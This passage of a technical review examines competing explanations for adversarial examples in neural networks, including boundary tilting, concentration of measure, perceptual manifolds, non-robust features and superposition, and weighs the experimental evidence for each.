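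Tanay and Griffin derive a formula for how many classifications change when a boundary tilts. In one of their cases, the variance of the data is a million times smaller along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° then changes the class of only 0.2% of inputs but shrinks the distance from an input to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random perturbation would rarely point along the direction of the tilt, so noise seldom moves an input across the boundary.

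They attribute strong tilting to overfitting, in which a model adapts to accidents of its training data. In experiments with linear classifiers, the tilt depended on regularization, a penalty on large weights that discourages overfitting. With a strong penalty, the classifier resembled one that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average, while a weak penalty let it tilt and become vulnerable. This is good evidence for linear models, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and the vulnerability changed with it. The evidence for deep networks is weaker. Goodfellow and colleagues found that other common remedies for overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not significantly reduce the networks' vulnerability.

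### One perturbation for many inputs and models

In a linear model, the worst perturbation depends only on the weights, so the perturbation that lowered the cat's score by 5 would lower every other input's score by 5 and flip any input with a score between 0 and 5. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed a similar effect in deep networks in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They found single perturbations, nearly invisible to people, that made a network misclassify most natural images. They attributed this to correlations in the shape of the decision boundary, because the shortest paths across it from different images tended to lie in a small set of shared directions. Universal perturbations are hard to reconcile with scattered pockets, because the same step would have to land in a different pocket from each image.

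Shared directions between models would also explain transfer. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much a perturbation made on a surrogate should raise the target's loss. Suppose the attacker takes a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient. If the target is roughly linear over that distance, its loss rises by about

$$\varepsilon \, \|g_{\text{target}}\| \cos\theta,$$

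where g is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The cosine measures gradient alignment. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, in which case the attack works as well as if the attacker knew the target in full. The length of the gradient measures how sensitive the target is to begin with. Both quantities helped to predict transfer in their experiments on handwritten digits and Android malware.

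Even weak alignment can matter. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.01 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.2 would give the attacker only a fifth of the full effect, but still 20 times what a random direction typically would.

Gradient alignment could also help resolve the conflict left by elShehaby and Matrawy's intrusion detectors, which withstood perturbations based on day-old gradients. If retraining changed the gradients' direction enough to explain this, computing the cosine between one day's gradients and the next day's would give a value close to zero. The formula is less useful for decision trees, which have no gradients.

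The alignment that would explain transfer itself needs an explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that different networks all come to resemble the same linear classifier because they learn from similar data. They tested this by giving one network's adversarial examples to a linear classifier and a radial basis function network. When the original network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the original network and the radial basis function network. The difference supports the hypothesis, but the researchers acknowledge that the hypothesis does not explain every shared error.

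### Concentration of measure

Other researchers have tried to prove that adversarial examples must exist for almost any classifier in a space with many dimensions. Their proofs rely on concentration of measure, the fact that most of a high-dimensional shape lies close to any part of it that is not extremely small.

On a sphere with thousands of dimensions, unlike on an ordinary globe, almost all of the surface is very close to the equator, whichever way one draws it. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32×32-pixel color image, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. The errors are farthest from the other points if they form a single round cap. Even then, half of the sphere lies within about 2.33/√3,072 = 0.042 of the cap, where 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top 1% of a bell curve. That is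 very short compared with the distance between two random points on the sphere, which is about 1.41.

A more accurate classifier gains little. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the distance rises only from 0.042 to 0.067.

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proved a result of this kind for an artificial task in which a model has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The theorem depends on the model only through its error rate, so it applies to any architecture and training method.

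The theorem assumes that the classifier gets more than a vanishingly small share of inputs wrong, which is realistic. It also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, which real images are not. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the second assumption. It requires only that the inputs of a class are not packed too densely into any part of the space, and its guarantee that adversarial examples exist weakens as the maximum density rises. Natural images are packed extremely densely because they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. At a high enough density, the guarantee no longer rules out a robust classifier. The theorems therefore show that high dimension can make adversarial examples unavoidable, but not that it does so for photographs, programs or network traffic.

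### Random convolutional networks

Other proofs make assumptions about the network instead of the data. Most concern random networks, whose weights still have their random values from before training. Results for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, are recent.

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, considers a network that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output. The input has d values, called channels, at each position. The first-layer weights are random, with every orientation equally likely. Rotating the channels has the same effect as rotating these weights, so the proof can keep the network fixed and rotate the input instead. For a large family of networks, reversing the sign of every input value reverses the sign of the output, so half of all rotations of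 the input give a positive output and half a negative one. By concentration of measure, almost every rotation lies close to one that gives the opposite sign. An input of length ‖x‖ therefore very probably has an adversarial example at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d or less. A second theorem covers ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers.

The proof does not show how to find the perturbation, and it requires many channels, while a color image has only three. The first theorem gives no bound for fewer than four channels, and with four, the permitted perturbation is longer than the input.

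In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) obtain a much shorter distance. For an input x of N values, most of them not close to zero, the distance is on the order of ‖x‖/√N, which is essentially the smallest possible. A single gradient step finds such a perturbation with a probability of at least 95%.

Their proof combines three facts about a random network, each of which holds with high probability: the output is at most a constant a in absolute value, the gradient has length at least a constant C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C of the input. Moving that distance against the gradient therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative. Moving the same distance along the gradient makes a negative output positive.

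This result proves the linear explanation for random networks, because the last of the three facts means that the network is almost linear near the input. But a random network has learned nothing, so its inputs have no correct class, and an "adversarial example" is just a nearby input with a different output. Its gradient is also nearly constant near the input, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur measured changes of more than 250% in trained networks. The theorem shows that networks can be fragile before training, but it does not show that trained networks remain fragile for the same reason. It also assumes a fixed number of layers, limits how fast the number of channels can grow from layer to layer, and excludes ReLU, although the researchers expect a similar proof to work for it. Daniely cites separate proofs for trained networks, but those networks have only two layers.

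### The inputs a model accepts with confidence

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the classes of trained networks instead of the boundary. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. They hypothesize that this set fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to it.

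Nobody can list all the images in such a set, so the researchers sample it. They start with an image whose pixel values are random numbers between 0 and 1. They repeatedly adjust the image to raise the probability of "cat", keeping every value between 0 and 1, and stop when the probability passes 0.9. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color images in ten classes, they collect up to a million samples for each set.

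They estimate the dimension of the set mainly with the participation ratio. If λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the jth of their principal directions, the ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, this equals k. A second method compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbor with its distance to the second nearest, and gives only a lower bound for sets of high dimension.

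The table compares the participation ratios of perceptual manifolds with those of natural images. CLIP has no fixed classes, so the researchers used images whose similarity to a text such as "a photo of a cat" was at least 0.6. Ordinary photographs of cats score only about 0.3.

| Model and images | Values per image | Perceptual manifold | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
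| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary network, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 94.78% of normal test images and none under attack. The images sampled from its "cat" set look like noise to a person.

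As a control, Salvatore and colleagues gave CLIP a string of random letters in place of a description. The set of images that matched the gibberish had about the same dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom", so the high dimension cannot come from the complexity of the concept. The result also suggests that the measurement shows little of what CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

To connect dimension with fragility, the researchers use a simplified model in which the perceptual manifold is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

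$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the remaining gap in the directions where the ellipsoid does extend, and it vanishes if the ellipsoid is large enough to reach the point. When the researchers simulated the model with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for those of full dimension. Two random points are 512 apart by the same measure.

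The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and that these manifolds lie farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of models by their accuracy under strong attacks, and both held. The squared distance from a random image rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. The most robust network they illustrate was 71.07% accurate under attack. Its lowest-dimensional manifolds had participation ratios between 80 and 140, and some samples from them were recognizable as horses, dogs and deer. A network that was 43.21% accurate under attack had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples looked like noise.

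### Cause or companion

These correlations do not show that high dimension causes fragility, and the sampling method may produce part of the pattern. Every sample starts as random noise, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, so its samples are still almost pure noise and have a ratio of about 3,060. A robust network requires a much larger change, which may pull the samples toward shared patterns and lower the ratio. Dimension and robustness would then be correlated because both depend on how much the noise must change before the network becomes confident.

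Starting from photographs instead of noise would test this. If a fragile network needs only tiny changes, the samples should still resemble photographs, and their participation ratio should be close to that of photographs. Salvatore and colleagues did measure distances from natural images, and these closely tracked the distances from noise. This supports distance as a measure of robustness but does not separate dimension from distance.

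In the strict mathematical sense, the dimension hardly differs between networks. If a network's output varies continuously and an image has a probability above 0.9, so do all images close enough to it. The set of such images therefore extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions, whether the network is robust or fragile. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread out. The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because a person would recognize a cat in a drawing or a noisy photograph, and a dataset of photographs leaves those out.

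In the ellipsoid formula, distance depends on size as well as dimension. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but an R of 1 would be at a squared distance of about 468, almost as far away as one with very few dimensions. The simulated value of 50 is also too large to explain actual attacks. The standard limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 is a change of up to 8/255 to each input value, so the squared distance is at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3.

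An experiment that changed the geometry and then measured robustness would be stronger evidence, but none of the networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared had been trained to lower the dimension of its perceptual manifold. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*. They trained networks one layer at a time to control, in each hidden layer, the ratio between the distance separating images of different classes and the distance separating images of the same class. On handwritten digits and grayscale CIFAR-10 images, these networks lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM and random noise than an ordinarily trained network. But the method changes the geometry inside the network, not the perceptual manifold in the input space, and it replaces the ordinary training procedure. FGSM is a weak attack by current standards, so a test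 with an adaptive attack could give a different result.

Geometric measures can also fail to track robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two networks with different amounts of adversarial training differed substantially in accuracy under attack, but their loss rose in similar ways and their gradients changed direction to a similar degree from one step to the next. (Durgule also calls this gradient alignment, but it compares steps of one attack, not two models.) The number of steps before the first misclassification distinguished the networks better, but that comes close to measuring robustness itself.

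### What geometry leaves out

Even a correct geometric explanation would show only that an error lies near an input, not which input features produce the error or why the model relies on them. The two invented intrusion detectors, one relying on "time to live" and the other on timing, both have a boundary close to their malicious inputs, so measuring distance could give the same result for both. Boundary tilting comes closest to identifying features, since it points to directions in which the training data hardly vary. But a direction that combines thousands of pixels or bytes has no obvious meaning, and the theory does not establish whether such a direction carries real information about the class.

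Human vision is also hard to explain if the number of input dimensions alone causes adversarial examples. A person and a network can receive the same pixels, but, as Salvatore and colleagues note, the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. As a partial exception, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found perturbations that also mislead people who see an image only briefly. People may have other weaknesses that nobody knows how to find, since an attacker cannot compute the gradient of a human brain. But if the number of pixels were a sufficient cause, a perturbation too small to notice should be able to change what a person with plenty of time sees, and researchers have not found one.

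## Explanations from predictive but fragile patterns in the data

Boundary tilting leaves open whether the directions an attack exploits carry information about the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that they often do. On this view, datasets contain patterns that predict the class even in new images but can be reversed by a small perturbation. People do not notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them. An attacker who reverses the patterns then changes the network's answer.

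### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" for any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image is. A feature in this sense can depend on thousands of pixels at once, unlike an input feature. They define their terms for a task with two classes, whose labels y are +1 and −1, and scale every f to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

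$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho.$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over inputs x and labels y from the data distribution D. The product y · f(x) is positive when the sign of f(x) matches the label, so a larger ρ means a better predictor. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \geq \gamma.$$

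Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may use on x, and inf stands for the lowest value they can reach. The feature must therefore still agree with the label on average after the worst perturbation of each input. A non-robust feature is useful, but under attack its average agreement with the label becomes negative. (Work on intrusion detection uses a different working definition.)

For example, suppose that one input equals the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each of 10,000 other inputs equals 0.02 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. After scaling, the single input and the sum of the 10,000 each have a usefulness of 0.89, and the sign of either one classifies 97.7% of cases correctly. If an attacker can change every input by 0.05, the usefulness of the single input falls only to 0.85, but that of the sum falls to −1.34.

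The most accurate classifier for these data gives both features equal weight. It is right 99.8% of the time on ordinary inputs and about 22% under attack. A classifier that uses only the single input is right 97.7% of the time on ordinary inputs and 97.1% under attack. Ordinary training favors the first classifier, while adversarial training favors the second because it minimizes the loss after the worst perturbation. This would explain why adversarial training somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

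Ilyas and colleagues also analyze two classes that follow bell-shaped distributions. They prove that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions. If the data vary little in some direction, a short step in that direction is large compared with the normal variation, so the best classifier is sensitive to it. This resembles boundary tilting, except that the sensitivity comes from real information in the data rather than from overfitting.

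### Images rebuilt from robust features

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, removing them from the training images should produce a more robust network without adversarial training. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter out the non-robust ones, assuming that such a network relies mainly on robust features.

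For each image in CIFAR-10, say a ship, they recorded the activations in the last hidden layer of this network. They then took a random training image, say a frog, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as the ship. They labeled the result "ship". The features that the robust network uses now match the label, while the rest still come from the frog. Because the starting image was chosen at random, those remaining features do not predict the label.

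They trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, and ε is the maximum ℓ2 length of the perturbation.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
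| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49% to 48.20%. In the control, rebuilding alone did not have this effect. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the images did not simply encode the filter's weights. Therefore, neither the architecture nor ordinary training makes a network fully vulnerable regardless of the data. But the new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

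### Learning from wrong labels

The other experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and used PGD to perturb the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabeled the image as the target class. The perturbations had an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per pixel value if spread evenly, so the images looked almost unchanged.

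In one version the target class was random, and in the other it was always the next class on the list, so that every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels. They did the same with nine groups of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives the percentage of test images that the new networks classified correctly.

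| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where every training image that looks like a cat to a person is labeled "deer". A network that learned the features people see would label ordinary cats as deer and get almost every test image wrong. The new network instead classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It had learned to recognize real deer from faintly perturbed pictures of cats, so the perturbations must have contained information about real deer and could not have exploited only accidents of the original network.

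A further control by Ilyas and colleagues supports this reading. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the new network matched the correct labels 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels, in which cats are "deer", 65.5% of the time. With perturbations from the ordinary network, it matched the correct labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels 16.2%. A small perturbation cannot reverse the features that a robust network uses, so in the control the visible animal predicted the label better than the perturbation did.

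The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same predictive patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns misleads all of them. This gives a reason for the gradient alignment between models that Demontis and colleagues measured. To test this explanation of transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the perturbed images with shifted labels. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the original network's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only five architectures.

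### Objections and replies

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who wrote the paper, answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019).

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the perturbations in the training set with random labels could contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label. The attack moves it 0.1 toward each image's assigned label, which creates a weak average agreement of 0.1 that a network can learn from. If cats are always labeled "dog" and dogs "cat", the agreement starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9, so the feature still points to the wrong class.

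Goh trained a linear model on ten provably robust features. When trained on the CIFAR-10 images with random labels, it classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly, so robust features could account for at least that much of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, the result for the ImageNet groups.) When trained on the images with shifted labels, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the shifted labels to exclude leakage, and Goh agreed that this version supports their thesis. The 43.7% from the shifted labels is therefore better evidence for the thesis than the 63.3% from the random labels.

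Eric Wallace suggested in another comment that the new network was merely copying the original one, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that it could not be copying weights, because the experiments work even when the two networks have different architectures. They added that if it was copying features, this was their own hypothesis, because the copied features could classify new images only if they were useful.

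Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He looked for perturbations that fool one network f but not ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, trained from different random starting weights. For an image with true class y and target class t, his method searches for a perturbed image x′ that minimizes

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

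The first term pushes f toward the target class, and the second keeps the other networks predicting the true class. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The table gives his results in percent. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the perturbed images predicted the correct label and how often it predicted the shifted one.

| Perturbations | Fool the original network | Fool a new network | Agreement with correct labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
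|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network almost every time, but they hardly transferred to other networks, and a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing about the correct classes. He calls such examples bugs. He also built a task in which images are nearly all black or nearly all white and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. A ResNet18 trained until it had memorized the wrong labels gave a different answer on almost every image when pixels changed by 0.01. After one pass through the data, the same network was still robust, so the weakness came from overfitting.

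Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing bugs will not solve the problem as long as some do. They added that examples that neither transfer nor work as training data strengthen the case for a link between transfer and useful features. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory narrower than the paper's title implies. They also cited the 43.7% and 16.2% as evidence that networks rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones when the two conflict. Nakkiran's result for PGD with the ℓ∞ norm is the reverse, 23.7% against 40.4%, so which features a network relies on more depends on the attack or the training.

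### A definition that admits too much

Nakkiran considers the formal definition vacuous, because every dataset has features that it counts as non-robust. For any robust feature, there is a fragile one that takes the same values on all the data. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed how to make a fragile feature that meets the definition by mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. The second model in the boundary tilting example is such a mixture. It meets the definition because it predicts the class and a small perturbation can reverse its prediction, but its fragile part contains no information about the class.

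Goh also made non-robust features of the kind Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, by combining many weak, fragile patterns that together distinguish trucks from frogs. The experiment with shifted labels can distinguish the two constructions, although the definition cannot. If the features were mixtures, the perturbations would reverse only their useless part. The useful part would still match the visible animal, so a new network would learn the wrong classes. Engstrom and colleagues made this point in reply, while accepting the flaw in the definition. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the definition, but it tests a whole training set rather than any particular feature.

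### Other training methods

The networks in these experiments learned to predict labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn in other ways. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 images to keep either robust or non-robust features and trained networks on them with four methods: ordinary classification; contrastive learning, in which a network learns similar representations for altered copies of the same image; masked image modeling, in which it fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, in which it removes added noise.

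Li and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. The lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one training method rather than "real" features.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Masked image modeling, for example, gains little from patterns too faint to see, so a network trained that way may never learn them. A low ratio then shows only that the network did not learn the pattern. The pattern may still predict the class, which is all that the definition requires. The results on transfer are a stronger challenge. Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained for classification but poorly between training methods,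 even when the architecture was the same. The account therefore has to include similar tasks, as well as similar data, among the reasons that networks share fragile patterns.

Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robust images were weak against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. When training used contrastive learning, accuracy fell to 0.23% under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. They infer that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability.

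### Separating bugs from features

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with wrong labels and obtained 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. They also tried to measure how many adversarial examples are bugs. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. They then measured how much a perturbation changed the four networks' average output, and divided this by the typical difference in that output between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the perturbation affects the other networks about as much as a real change of class would, and a value near 0 suggests a bug in the attacked network.

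When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 3/255, 39.6% of the successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1. With a limit of 8/255, only 0.2% did. Bugs therefore seem to need smaller perturbations, while stronger attacks mostly change patterns that the networks share. The measure assumes that a perturbation which affects other networks uses features of the data, so its scores are not independent evidence for the explanation of transfer. Crawford and colleagues support the assumption by showing that a new network learns almost nothing from examples designed not to transfer, reaching 11.3% accuracy with random labels.

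They also tested sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It reduced the share of scores below 0.1 at the 3/255 limit from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average perturbation needed to change the shared patterns stayed at an ℓ2 length of 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. The method removed many bugs but left the fragile patterns intact, which is good evidence that the two weaknesses have different causes.

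Crawford and colleagues explain the weakness of the rebuilt images differently from Li and colleagues. With perturbations limited to 8/255, their adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate, while a network trained on robust images was 2.0% accurate. If bugs caused this gap, most successful attacks on the second network should have scored near 0, but only 9.6% scored below 0.1. They suggest that a robust feature can be made up of many fragile ones, which a new network learns separately. The rebuilt images would then still have contained fragile features, and the first experiment by Ilyas and colleagues would have removed only part of the proposed cause.

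### Fragile patterns in medical images

Non-robust features occur in medical images as well as everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with random target classes on five sets of medical images. For tissue samples in nine classes, the new network reached 59.24% accuracy, averaged over the classes, compared with 11% for guessing. For chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50%. Random targets allow the leakage that Goh described, so part of this accuracy may come from robust features.

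Mouton and colleagues also tested networks on images with blur, noise and other defects. On the tissue samples, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, while an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 76.08% to 45.78%. Relying on fragile patterns seems to raise accuracy on clean images and lower it on defective ones, even without an attacker.

### What the account predicts

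The account predicts that a network can learn the true classes from adversarial perturbations alone, and several teams have confirmed this. It also predicts that a new network should learn the most from the examples that transfer best. Adversarial examples would contradict the account if they fooled many independently trained networks but a new network trained on them learned nothing about ordinary images. Nakkiran's examples don't contradict it, because they also fail to transfer.

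*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that PGD examples transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers but more strongly between adversarially trained ones, even across architectures. If non-robust features caused most transfer, one would expect the opposite, since adversarial training discourages networks from using them. Fooling a robust network may require changing robust features, which other robust networks also use. Non-robust features would then be only one cause of transfer. This would not explain why transfer between the ordinary classifiers was weak, when more than half of Nakkiran's ordinary PGD examples fooled a new network.

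The claim that non-robust features cause some adversarial examples is hard to refute, because anyone can classify a counterexample as a bug. A claim about what share of adversarial examples they cause would be easier to test, and Crawford and colleagues' measurements are a step toward one. A loss of accuracy after adversarial training is also weak evidence, since Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training does not find it. Stevinson and colleagues object that the account makes few quantitative predictions about which perturbations succeed, and instead look for an explanation in overlapping representations inside the network.

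### Why it cannot name the pattern behind one error

Suppose a network classifies a perturbed image of a cat as a deer. This account suggests that the perturbation added a pattern typical of deer, but it does not identify the pattern. Usefulness and robustness are measured as averages over a whole dataset, so they do not show which feature decided one prediction. Subtracting the original image from the perturbed one shows which pixels changed, but countless features computed from those pixels would change too. The error might also be a bug, with no useful pattern behind it.

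The effect of a fragile pattern may depend on the image it appears in. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, studied the 4.28% of unmodified ImageNet test images that an ordinary network misclassified and a robust one got right. Removing fine detail corrected 31.8% of the errors, which suggests that the detail had misled the ordinary network, although accuracy on these images started at zero, so any change to the images could only raise it. But when the researchers transferred the fine detail to another photograph, the network gave that photograph the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time. The detail misled the network only in combination with the rest of the image. This cannot hold for every fragile pattern, because universal perturbations work on most images.

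Correctly identifying a non-robust feature would not tell a defender whether it reflects a real property of the malware or an accident of how the data was recorded. In the two invented intrusion detectors, the "time to live" value is a recording accident and the regular timing is a real property of the malware. Both could count as non-robust features, because both predict attacks in the training data and an attacker can reverse both. The definition does not separate them because it measures usefulness only on the distribution that produced the data.

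## Explanations from overlapping internal representations

A network can use a pattern in its data, robust or not, only if its layers can represent it. There may be far more useful patterns than a layer has dimensions, but the network can fit in the extra ones by letting their representations overlap, which is called superposition. Several groups of researchers argue that adversarial attacks exploit this overlap.

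### More internal features than dimensions

The numbers that a layer passes on to the next layer are its activations. An internal feature is a concept, such as "has fur", that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. Suppose internal feature i has the direction vᵢ, of length 1, and is present with strength aᵢ. The activations h are then the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. A later layer can estimate the strength of internal feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ:

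$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference, the part of the estimate that comes from other internal features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but an n-dimensional space can hold only n such directions. The space can hold many more directions that are nearly at right angles, and their number grows exponentially with n.

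In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks learn to use superposition. They trained a network to compress five numbers of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the numbers were rarely zero, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important and ignored the rest. When each number was zero 80% of the time, the network represented four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

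Overlapping representations work because internal features that are rarely present seldom interfere with one another. A ReLU unit with a negative bias can also remove small amounts of interference, because it outputs zero for anything below a threshold. But both depend on typical inputs, and an attacker can choose an atypical one. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. Raising each of the others by 0.05 raises the first feature's estimated strength by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, ten times as much as raising the first feature itself by 0.05.

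Small changes add up here as they do in the linear explanation, but superposition also gives a reason for the small weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that more data may not remove these weights, because overlap can be the best solution even with unlimited training data. Boundary tilting, by contrast, is thought to come from overfitting.

"Toy Models of Superposition" tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples by attacking its networks with perturbations up to a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of internal features per dimension. The researchers were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

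### Four classes in two dimensions

A small classifier shows how overlap can change an answer. It takes four numbers, each measuring the evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The classifier compresses the four numbers into two dimensions by giving each class a direction, then scores each class by the dot product of the compressed input with that class's direction.

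| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Original evidence | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
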